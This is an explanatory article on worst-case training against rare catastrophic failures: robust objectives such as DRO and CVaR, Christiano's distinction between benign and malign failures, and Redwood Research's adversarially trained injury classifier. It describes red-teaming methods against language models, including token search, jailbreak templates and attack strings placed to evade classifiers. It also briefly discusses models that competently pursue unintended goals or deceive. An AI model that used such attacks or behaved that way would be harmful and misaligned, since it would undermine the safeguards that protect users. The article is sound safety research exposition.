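# Worst-case optimisation and relaxed adversarial training for avoiding catastrophic failures in learned policies

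## Average performance and rare catastrophes

A machine-learning system can do well on average, pass its developers' tests, and still do something irreversible on an input that nobody tried. Worst-case optimisation addresses this risk by training the system on the inputs where it would do the most harm, as well as on those it usually meets. Relaxed adversarial training is one proposed way to do this. An adversary, which may be a person or a program, searches for situations in which the system would act disastrously, but these situations need not meet all the constraints of real ones.

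A policy is a trained model seen as a rule that maps observations to actions or outputs. For example, it might map a camera image to a turn of the steering wheel, or a question to a paragraph of text. Developers train a policy by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how bad the output is for a given input. The inputs used in training come from a training distribution, which describes the possible inputs and how often each occurs. In real use, the inputs come from a deployment distribution, which may contain other inputs or the same ones in different proportions.

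Ordinary training minimises the average loss. For a policy π with parameters θ, the quantity is

L(θ) = E[ loss(π_θ(x), x) ], with x drawn from the training distribution,

and developers estimate it by averaging over the inputs they have sampled. The formula puts no limit on the loss for any single input. An input with probability p and loss c adds p × c to the average, so a one-in-a-million input with a loss of 1,000 adds 0.001, which is easily lost in the noise of training. If that input never turns up in the sample, it adds nothing at all. Testing on fresh data has the same gap. The usual practice of training on one data set and testing on another reveals average-case performance, as the AI laboratory DeepMind (2019) pointed out, and leaves the worst case open.

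Even a concept as familiar as a stop sign has rare cases. A driver should ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt, attached to an open gate, or held upside down by a traffic officer. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) used this example to argue that more data would not be enough, since models trained on petabytes of driving data still failed on unusual road scenes. They also cited the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

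### A network with twenty switches

A very small network makes the gap between average and worst case easy to calculate. Its input is a row of 20 switches, each on (1) or off (0). It has one hidden unit, an intermediate number between input and output:

h = max(0, number of switches on − 19).

The network outputs a harm score, s = 5h − 1, and fails when s is above 0. Failure here represents a catastrophe. The network is a made-up example, not a trained model, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand.

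| Switches on | Number of such inputs | h | Harm score s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | 1,048,555 | 0 | −1 | safe |
| 19 | 20 | 0 | −1 | safe |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 4 | failure |

The twenty switches give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, and exactly one of them causes failure. If each switch is on or off with equal chance, the average harm score is about −0.999995, against −1 for a network that never fails. A test on 10,000 random inputs misses the failure 99% of the time, and even a test on a million misses it about 39% of the time. In a service that handles a million random inputs a day, the network would fail about once a day. The score is −1 with nineteen switches on, the same as with none, so it can't be used to detect that an input is close to causing failure.

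All of this assumes that deployment looks like training. Suppose that in real use each switch is on 90% of the time. All twenty are then on for 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of inputs, and each of those inputs causes a failure that testers reasonably considered negligible.

### When errors can wait for correction

A spam filter that failed once in a million messages would be very good. Whether such a rate is tolerable elsewhere depends on how much harm one failure does and whether anyone can repair it. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) makes this distinction for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Developers can then wait for tricky inputs to arrive, accept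 some bad decisions, and retrain, without having to anticipate those inputs.

In Christiano's formal version, a policy makes T decisions. Any one decision can change the value of the whole outcome by at most ρ, assuming good behaviour afterwards, and new data can influence the policy only after a delay of k decisions. The aim is to fall short of the value an aligned policy would have achieved by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. Because each decision is valued on the assumption that all later ones are good, the total shortfall is exactly the sum of the shortfalls of the single decisions, so training that reduces the average error also reduces the total. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and leaving out the constant, the permitted shortfall per decision is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. The proof covers only convex losses, which have no false minima for training to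 get stuck in. For neural networks, which lack that property, Christiano relied on a heuristic argument that something similar should hold.

The bound becomes useless when ρ is as large as everything at stake. A policy could then destroy all of it in one step and still satisfy the guarantee, and retraining afterwards would not undo the loss. This is the high-stakes setting described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022), where catastrophically bad outcomes are possible and the aim has to be avoiding worst-case failures. Daniel Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that he thought a really intelligent system with almost any ability to influence the world could cause irrecoverable catastrophes in a small number of actions.

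A policy can be unsafe even when no single decision carries high stakes. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps, and noted that things could still go badly wrong if people did not understand the steps. The fault in that case lies in the objective, because the policy does badly by a standard nobody has managed to measure. Christiano roughly divided alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. Worst-case training is meant to solve the second problem, mostly on the assumption that somebody can recognise a catastrophe when shown one.

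### Catastrophes and acceptable behaviour

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In *Safe RL + Human Intervention*, a set of slides on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), Evans contrasted an ordinary mistake, such as a car driving too slowly, with a catastrophe, such as a car leaving the road and hitting somebody. Evans required zero catastrophes both during and after training. Christiano's essay includes a version in which only catastrophes after training count. That standard is more natural for methods that provoke bad behaviour on purpose, provided they do it where the actions have no real effect.

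A catastrophe checker is a person, model or program that decides which actions count as catastrophic. Christiano, who called it an oracle, suggested a quality analyst reading a transcript of what the policy observed and did. The checker should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the policy made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that it ought to have been able to handle. The decision has to matter because, as a commenter on the essay observed, an environment free to do anything could produce the terrible observation whatever the policy did. A checker that judged outcomes alone would then condemn every policy, whereas Christiano's set-up assumes that at least some policies never trigger the checker, whatever the environment does.

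If the checker could approve every action before it took effect, much of the difficulty would go away. Christiano ruled this out because there is no time to wait for an analyst while the car is moving. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* assumes a checker C that is affordable to use when training a model M but too expensive to run on all of M's outputs afterwards. The aim is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) reports a catastrophe when x comes from a given distribution. For the twenty-switch network, the checker is the trivial rule "s is above 0", and the probability under random switches is 1 in 1,048,576. Real checkers also make errors, which matter more once the adversary may offer descriptions of situations, or pseudo-inputs, in place of concrete inputs.

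A policy can avoid every catastrophe by doing nothing, but a car that stays in the garage transports no one. Christiano therefore judged a learning method by both the probability of catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs.

The same thought lies behind a broader term, acceptability. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, took from Christiano two conditions that a useful notion of acceptable behaviour has to meet:

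- If the model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, we can be happy with it.
- Requiring the model always to behave acceptably doesn't make a hard task much harder.

Developers need a standard strict enough to exclude everything irreversible and loose enough that a competent policy can meet it on every input, but these conditions are in tension. "Never make an error" would satisfy anyone as a standard of behaviour but makes almost any task impossible, while "never crash the computer" is easy to meet but permits most disasters. Hubinger accordingly counted honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting as acceptable. He named corrigibility (not resisting correction by humans), non-deception and myopia (not pursuing long-range plans) as things one might want the standard to include. The definition cannot settle whether any of them meets both conditions.

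One option is to add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the loss. Hubinger expected any safe system to include something like this, but the result is still an average, and it holds only while deployment inputs resemble training inputs. If the twenty-switch network is trained on 10,000 random inputs with a penalty of 1,000 for failure, the penalty never applies in 99 runs out of 100.

### Incompetence and competent harm

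Acceptable behaviour on every input is still a demanding requirement, and Christiano proposed a weaker one in a February 2018 essay on worst-case performance, where he distinguished benign from malign failures. In a benign failure, the system doesn't know how to handle a novel situation and performs poorly; its behaviour may be erratic or may serve an outside attacker. In a malign failure, the system continues to behave competently but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. "Benign" means only that the system has no harmful aim. If it controls something dangerous, a benign failure can kill people, much as human incompetence can.

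Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He considered malign failures less likely and thought they might be avoidable even in the worst case, partly because of how models become competent. Gradient descent, which adjusts parameters step by step to lower the loss, makes part of a model intelligent only insofar as that part does something on the training inputs. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that already runs during training, under conditions that happen not to lead to harm. Someone who could interpret that machinery might recognise the danger without finding the input that triggers it.

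The twenty-switch network partly illustrates his idea. Its hidden unit outputs 0 on every input but one. To get that output, the unit first computes the number of switches that are on, minus 19, which is −9 when ten switches are on and 0 when nineteen are. The network therefore tests for the condition on every input, even when the unit's output doesn't show it. The test may not be this easy to read in a large model, and this network has no intelligence to misuse.

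No experiment supports this argument about how training works, and Christiano called the discussion extremely subtle. The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches over all strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A slight error in the prediction looks like plain incompetence, but it directs a capable search against what the person wants. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible rather than optimal behaviour would make the distinction clearer, but called this hope highly speculative. Hendrycks and colleagues described a milder case, in which a digital assistant knows how to book flights with a credit card but books the wrong destination.

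### Three routes to worst-case performance

The 2016 essay already described a method that works in principle. Before each real episode, it runs the policy in every possible environment. Whenever the checker finds a catastrophe, the method adds that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts again. This process converges for a competent learner, but the number of environments grows exponentially with the number of binary switches that define them. A computer can go through the roughly one million environments that 20 switches allow in moments, but 300 switches allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

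In 2018 Christiano listed three techniques that might replace the impossible search. He did not claim that they were new, and he wrote as an outsider to all three fields.

- Adversarial training: an adversary looks for inputs on which the policy acts catastrophically, and developers train the policy to behave well on them. Whatever the adversary misses stays in the policy. Christiano asked the reader to suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The twentieth would take twelve days and the fortieth about 35,000 years.
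- Verification: developers look for a certificate, a proof that no input in a stated set makes the policy violate a stated property. Proofs about large models are very hard to obtain, and it is unclear how to write "catastrophe" down as a property one could prove anything about.
- Transparency: researchers study the policy's internal computation to learn under what conditions it would fail. Training repeatedly against whatever they find may remove the failures they can understand and leave the ones they can't. Christiano's advice to a developer with shaky guarantees was to treat such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

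He expected each of them to work much better with an overseer considerably smarter than the policy, perhaps a human assisted by AI systems. Even so, he thought the difficulty of worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons why aligning systems built with existing kinds of machine learning might be impossible.

The routes can also support one another. An adversary could use transparency tools to decide where to look, and a proof method can be seen as widening the set of attacks until the adversary's problem becomes tractable. Christiano also suggested that the adversary might directly control part of the policy's internal computation. In the twenty-switch network, the adversary would set h to 1 without finding the one input that produces it. But an adversary with too much power can make any policy fail catastrophically, even one that no real input would cause to fail.

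## Training objectives that weight the worst cases

Finding an input on which a policy fails is useful only if training then gives that input enough weight to change the policy, and training on the average loss may not. Several other objectives put extra weight on the cases where the policy does worst, and each protects against something slightly different.

In the formulas below, ℓ(θ, x) is the loss on input x of a policy with parameters θ, and P is the training distribution. In this notation, ordinary training is

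min_θ E[ ℓ(θ, x) ], with x from P.

### From the average to the maximum

Minimax loss replaces the average with the maximum over a set X of possible inputs:

min_θ max_x ℓ(θ, x), with x in X.

A worst-case objective minimises the maximum loss over a set of inputs X, regardless of how often each input occurs. If that maximum stays below the catastrophe threshold, no input in X can cause a catastrophe. But suppose X includes a pedestrian who jumps out a metre in front of the car, and every policy incurs the same large loss. If that case sets the maximum, a reckless policy scores no worse than a careful one.

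Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lies between these two. Developers choose a set 𝒬 of distributions that the policy might meet and minimise the expected loss under the worst of them:

min_θ max_Q E[ ℓ(θ, x) ], with x from Q and Q in 𝒬.

If 𝒬 contains only P, this is ordinary training. If 𝒬 contains every distribution over X, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst input, and the objective becomes minimax loss. With a 𝒬 between these extremes, DRO protects against changes in how often different inputs occur. Choosing 𝒬 is difficult. A very general choice, such as every distribution within some distance of P, can produce models tuned to implausible conditions, according to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019).

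They used a narrower version called group DRO. Developers first label the training data with groups, for example by combining what a photograph shows with its background. 𝒬 then consists of all mixtures of the groups. Since the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst single group, the objective simplifies to

min_θ max_g E[ ℓ(θ, x) ], with x from group g.

This protects a small group from being outvoted by a large one. Within each group it is still an average.

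Conditional value at risk (CVaR) needs no labels. Meng and Gower (2023), in *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond*, define it as the average of the top quantile of the losses, so that with α = 5% it is the mean loss over the worst 5% of cases. An equivalent formula is

CVaR_α(θ) = min_η { η + (1/α) E[ max(0, ℓ(θ, x) − η) ] },

where the best η is the threshold that cuts off the worst fraction α, and only losses above it count. CVaR is also a form of DRO. In the version that Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analysed, an adversary may reweight the cases but can't give any case more than 1/α times its ordinary weight. For α = 5% the limit is a factor of 20. Setting α to 1 gives the mean, and shrinking it towards 0 gives the maximum.

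Minimax regret deals with the unavoidable accident. The regret of a policy on an input is its loss minus the lowest loss that any available policy could achieve there, and training minimises the largest regret:

min_θ max_x [ ℓ(θ, x) − min_θ′ ℓ(θ′, x) ].

The jumping pedestrian now adds no regret, because no policy could have done better. But a policy with low regret can still cause a catastrophe if every available policy causes one. Calculating regret also requires knowing the lowest achievable loss. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, could calculate regret exactly because their policies moved around a small grid with a goal and some hazardous cells. Researchers mostly apply the regret objective to agents that act over many steps.

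### Two policies compared

Policy A loses 0.10 on every case. Policy B loses 0.05 on 99% of cases and 3.0 on the other 1%.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.10 | 0.0795 | B |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.10 | 0.64 | A |
| Maximum loss | 0.10 | 3.0 | A |
| Worst group, if the bad 1% has its own label | 0.10 | 3.0 | A |
| Maximum regret, if only A and B are available | 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 | 3.0 − 0.10 = 2.90 | A |

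The worst 5% of B's cases are the bad 1% plus 4% that are ordinary, so their mean is (1 × 3.0 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.64. The adversary's version gives the same number, because multiplying the weight of the bad cases by 20 makes them 20% of the total, and 0.2 × 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.64.

The ranking depends on how developers label the groups and choose α. If they had labelled the data so that bad cases made up 1% of every group, B's loss would be 0.0795 in each group and group DRO would favour B. If one in a million of B's cases were bad instead of one in a hundred, the mean of its worst 5% would be about 0.0501, well below A's 0.10, and the tail average would favour A only if α were smaller than about 1 in 17,000. A tail average protects against failures that are rare compared with α only if their losses are extremely high.

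### How developers train for the worst case

The worst case changes as the policy improves, so training usually alternates between updating the worst case and updating the policy. The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight. Each step takes an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the policy's parameters on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight. If policy B's ordinary and bad cases form two groups of equal weight and the step size is 0.1, one update on each moves the weights to about 0.43 and 0.57. An earlier algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Their proof that it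 converges covers only convex losses.

A simpler approach is to give rare groups a fixed extra weight. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights produces the robust solution, but finding it requires solving the robust problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. On two image tasks, fixed weights came within six percentage points of group DRO's accuracy on the worst group. On a language task, their worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

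For CVaR, the usual method computes the losses in a batch and takes gradients only from the worst ones. With 100 examples and α = 5%, only five examples determine the update. This makes the gradient noisier and also biased, because the worst five of a hundred tend to understate the true tail. Levy and colleagues proved that this bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn) for batches of n examples. They also proved that, for convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations grows in proportion to 1/α, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Training therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many gradient evaluations as ordinary training when α is 1%, and a million times as many when α is one in a million. In their experiments with linear image classifiers, however, the batch bias became negligible for batches as small as ten.

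In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data, so the cut-off for "worst" moves whenever the policy changes. Applying the standard gradient formula to the worst samples ignores this, and *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) includes an example in which the resulting error is arbitrarily large. The correct estimator weights each bad sample by how far its return falls below the cut-off.

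### Models that fit all their training data

All these objectives need the policy to do badly on some of its training cases. A large network may not, and Sagawa and colleagues showed how much this matters. They trained standard networks on three data sets with a misleading pattern:

- Waterbirds: most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training photographs show one on land.
- CelebA: the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 faces belong to blond men.
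- MultiNLI: the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually go with contradiction.

With standard settings, ordinary training reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the training examples in every group, but the worst group's accuracy on new examples was far lower. When every training loss is near zero, so are the mean, the worst-group mean and the maximum, which leaves a robust objective almost nothing to improve.

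| Worst-group accuracy on new examples | Ordinary training, standard settings | Group DRO, standard settings | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA and improved it by less than a point on MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, though the worst group still lagged about 20 points behind the average. The large and consistent gains came with regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by stopping training early. When the model can't get everything right, the objective affects which errors remain. Ordinary training leaves more of them in the rare group, while group DRO reduces errors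 there but lowers average accuracy by as much as three points. A strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect to early stopping on the two image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI.

Models also generalise worse on small groups than on large ones. Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding a term proportional to 1/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. On Waterbirds, with the strong penalty, this term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

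Later work mostly supports this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to classifiers after ordinary training. Group DRO generally corrected them better than retraining only the last layer, but the initial losses were often so small that the parameters barely changed. On one data set, it improved results for minority groups but reduced accuracy for majority groups.

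Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how much extra weight a rare class needs when developers retrain only the last layer. Their formula, for squared loss and normally distributed data, depends on δ, the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the usual rule gives it a weight of 4, the ratio of the class sizes. With δ = 0.2, the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is 7. A finite weight can equalise them only if the number of rare-class examples is more than half the number of features. With 500 features, developers would need more than 250 such examples, which would be hard to collect if each one is a near-disaster.

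Very small groups cause other problems. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee for group DRO that is limited by the size of the smallest group. In medical imaging, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that all the weight can collapse onto a single hard group when the data set is small and the weights change quickly. One group in that study had five training samples. To prevent the collapse, the paper penalises moving too far from equal weights, which also moves the objective back towards an average.

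### Results for language models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) replaced the average reward with CVaR for GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The models had to continue negative film reviews positively and toxic comments without toxicity. Training began with whole batches and gradually narrowed to the worst episodes, because a model trained on only those from the start would not have seen its successes. The risk-averse models did better than ordinary RLHF on the most negative prompts and, by the researchers' account, over all prompts.

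CVaR can refer to two different tails. Chaudhary and colleagues concentrated on the prompts with the worst results. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines the tail as the worst responses to each prompt. This second definition helps when a model occasionally answers an ordinary question terribly. But if training then averages over prompts, a rare prompt that always produces a terrible answer gets no extra weight.

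Results for the other robust objectives are mixed. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians. Standard group DRO lowered the scores of the three smaller models, by 1.9 points on average for the main labels. The paper's version of group DRO smooths each group's loss over time and adds weight only to groups that stay hard, without taking any from easy ones. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about one point on average. Stronger regularisation again helped, this time in all nine groups.

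The alternating updates are another difficulty. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes them as unstable and impractical for language models. It develops more tractable algorithms, which were more robust when evaluation preferences differed from training preferences. However, Fodeh and colleagues reweighted groups in a 70-billion-parameter model, so the problem may be less severe when the adversary controls only a few group weights.

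Some of the clearest gains are in capability rather than safety. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the model solved them and shifted training towards the hard groups. The share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by 9 to 13% in relative terms. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) put more weight on difficult parts of a response and gained 4.4 percentage points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Such hard cases appear often in training, so they are much easier to reweight than a catastrophe that nobody has yet observed.

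### Cases missing from the sample

Reweighting can only act on cases in the sample. In the finite-sample formula for CVaR, the adversary distributes weight only over the N training points. Group DRO is likewise limited to the examples in each group, and in practice the maximum loss is taken only over inputs the developers have tried.

A sample of 100,000 random inputs contains the twenty-switch network's one failing input only about 9% of the time. Taking the harm score as the loss, the objectives have these values:

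| Objective | Failing input absent | Failing input present once |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1 | −0.99995 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | −1 | −0.999 |
| Maximum | −1 | 4 |

If the sample doesn't include the input with all twenty switches on, every objective equals −1, as it would for a network that never fails. Using regret doesn't help, because the network already does as well as possible on each input in the sample. A developer could define "all twenty switches on" as its own group, but only if they already suspected that combination, in which case they could test it directly.

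Even unlimited data would not fix the problem with the 5% tail mean, which would be about −0.9999. If each switch is on 90% of the time in deployment, the failing input is about 127,000 times as common there as in training, but this objective only allows for inputs becoming up to 20 times as common.

The same limit applies to a language model's outputs, because ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only if the model produces it, and a model produces fewer bad responses as it improves. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, measured this with a small model, a single prompt and responses of at most two tokens (words or pieces of words), which let them calculate the total probability of an offensive response exactly. Standard methods reduced it quickly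 at first and then made little further progress. They then trained a second model to propose low-reward responses and penalised the first model for them. With the same number of samples, this reduced the probability much further than the standard methods did, at almost the same average reward. The second model searches for bad outputs but not for the inputs that provoke them, because the experiment used a fixed prompt and the general method takes prompts from the developers' data set.

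## Searching for inputs that cause failure and training on them

Reweighting can't help with an input that nobody has tried, so adversarial training adds a search for such inputs. It works as a loop:

1. An adversary proposes inputs that the current policy may handle badly.
2. The policy responds, and a catastrophe checker judges each response.
3. Developers add the failures to the training data, together with the behaviour they want.
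4. They retrain the policy, and the adversary starts again on the new version.

One pass through the loop would be enough for the twenty-switch network if the adversary found the one failing input. A real policy may fail on many inputs, and fixing one failure can leave others, so developers repeat the loop. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked the current model in every round, added 200 new examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

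### Gradient search for continuous inputs

The loop is an approximate way to solve a nested problem:

min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ) ], with x from P and δ in Δ.

Here δ is a change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the adversary may make. In the inner maximisation, the adversary finds the change that causes the greatest loss for a fixed policy. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed inputs. Because the objective still averages over x, it protects the policy only near typical training inputs. If Δ lets the adversary turn any input into any other, the objective becomes minimax loss.

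For images, Δ usually allows only changes too small for a person to notice, such as making each pixel slightly lighter or darker. These changes don't alter the correct answer, so nobody has to check it again.

The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). The adversary calculates how the loss would respond to a slight change in each part of the input, then moves every part a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the permitted set, the adversary moves it back to the nearest permitted point. In symbols, one step is

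δ ← Π( δ + η · sign(∇_δ ℓ(θ, x + δ)) ),

where η is the step size and Π is the projection back into Δ. (Since the adversary raises the loss, this is strictly speaking ascent.)

Suppose the input is two numbers, a and b, both 0.5, the loss is 3a − 2b, and the adversary may change each number by at most 0.1. With a step size of 0.07, the first step changes a by +0.07 and b by −0.07. A second step would bring the total changes to +0.14 and −0.14, but the projection cuts these back to +0.1 and −0.1. The loss has risen from 0.5 to 1.0, the highest value within the limits.

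Each PGD step requires another gradient calculation, so taking ten steps before every update multiplies the computation needed for training by about eleven. A neural network's loss can have many peaks, and PGD may stop at a low one. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst loss, so an unsuccessful search doesn't show that the policy is safe.

PGD has almost no chance of finding an input that makes the twenty-switch network fail. If each switch becomes a slider that runs from 0 to 1, the gradient is zero wherever the sliders add up to less than 19, so the search has no direction to follow. Randomly set sliders have a 1 in 20! chance, or about 1 in 2.4 × 10¹⁸, of adding up to more than 19.

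### Why text needs other adversaries

Words can't be changed by degrees, the way a pixel can be made 1% brighter. Even a small edit, such as adding "not" to a sentence, can change the correct answer. Ziegler and colleagues noted that most automatic attacks on language models either use tasks where a program can work out the right answer or allow only small edits that are assumed to leave it unchanged. Without either restriction, somebody has to judge whether each proposed failure is real.

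Adversaries for text fall into a few classes:

- Human writers can draw on their understanding of the task, but they are slow and expensive.
- Language-model adversaries write or rewrite prompts, often using the target's last response to improve the next attempt. In a variant that the AI company Anthropic calls abstractive red-teaming, the search is for whole categories of user queries that reliably provoke bad behaviour.
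- Token search changes the text piece by piece. Gradient-guided versions use the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, then run the model on a sample of them and keep the best. Other versions build up a string one token at a time, keeping several of the most damaging partial strings.
- Templates wrap a request in a fixed disguise. They need no optimisation and are very cheap.

Token search, like PGD, works poorly when the score does not change as the input gets closer to one that causes failure. In the twenty-switch network, a search that flips one switch at a time has no change in score to follow unless it starts with at least nineteen switches on. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 inputs meet that condition.

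### Redwood Research's "avoid injuries" project

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a project that used people as the main adversaries. Their system had to read three sentences of a story and write a fourth without introducing a physical injury to any character. Injuries stood in for catastrophes because non-experts could recognise them fairly easily, though no simple rule could detect them.

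The system's generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters fine-tuned on fan fiction, proposed a sentence. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system rejected the sentence and the generator proposed another. Only the classifier underwent adversarial training, and a failure meant accepting a sentence that introduced an injury.

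Contractors acted as the catastrophe checker and labelled the examples. The first classifier trained on 166,210 story snippets, with any that the contractors had marked "Unsure" counted as injurious. Three adversaries then attacked in turn:

- Contractors wrote examples by hand. They could see the classifier's score and submitted an injurious snippet once the score fell below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
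- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each lowered the score. This added 4,904.

The tool in effect gave people a token search while leaving them to judge whether the story still contained an injury.

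The researchers also made the filter very conservative. They looked for the lowest threshold that barely affected the quality of the writing, and settled on values of about 0.2%. At that level the classifier rejected around a quarter of harmless snippets and more than half of the generator's proposals. Readers comparing the final system's sentences with unfiltered ones preferred the filtered version 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The filter could be this strict because the generator could write another sentence whenever one was rejected. Ziegler and colleagues did not know whether this approach would work as well for open-ended tasks in general.

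To measure robustness, they timed how long contractors took to find a failure:

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (95% interval 16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the effort needed to find failures in both cases. The final classifier also correctly classified most of the examples written against earlier versions. Examples written against the final classifier caused the earlier versions to fail nearly as often, which suggests that retraining fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

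On ordinary inputs, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Of 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 were injurious. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and one intermediate version missed three. The low failure rate therefore came from the strict threshold. Two misses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 7 failures per 100,000 snippets.

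Doubling an attacker's effort is a small gain for a system that must never fail. One critic had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that no unassisted person could find a failure, and guessed that the first doubling was by far the easiest. Raising the time needed to find a failure from 44 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours would take more than eleven further doublings.

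In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (September 2022), Redwood Research said the results fell well short of the target and that it regretted the positive tone of the original announcement. After the paper came out, a team member used the tool to write a blatantly violent example in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below even the conservative threshold. The classifier hadn't really learned its training examples either. With an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless, although contractors had labelled most of them injurious.

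Redwood Research offered several explanations. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier got little training on the worst failures. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse the same simple tactics. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs specific to these attacks.

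The choice of task was another problem, because a classifier may let an injury through just because it misunderstands a sentence, which is a benign failure in Christiano's sense. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but we would learn little from this about preventing harm that a model causes competently. The team wanted future tasks in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe, because a model able to cause one should also be able to learn not to. Redwood did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since poor training choices could also explain the results.

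### Attacks that training did not include

A policy that learns to recognise the signs of one attack may miss a different attack that lacks them. For example, a classifier trained against messages that end in strings of odd characters could learn to flag such endings. This would protect it from many attacks of the same kind but not from a fluent paraphrase.

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained text classifiers built from two families of open language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Training against a strong gradient-guided token search also protected the models from a weaker search that did not use gradients. Both attacks added a string to the end of the text. When the attack inserted the string near the end instead, larger spam classifiers kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When it put the string at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, though the researchers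 ran that test only once per model.

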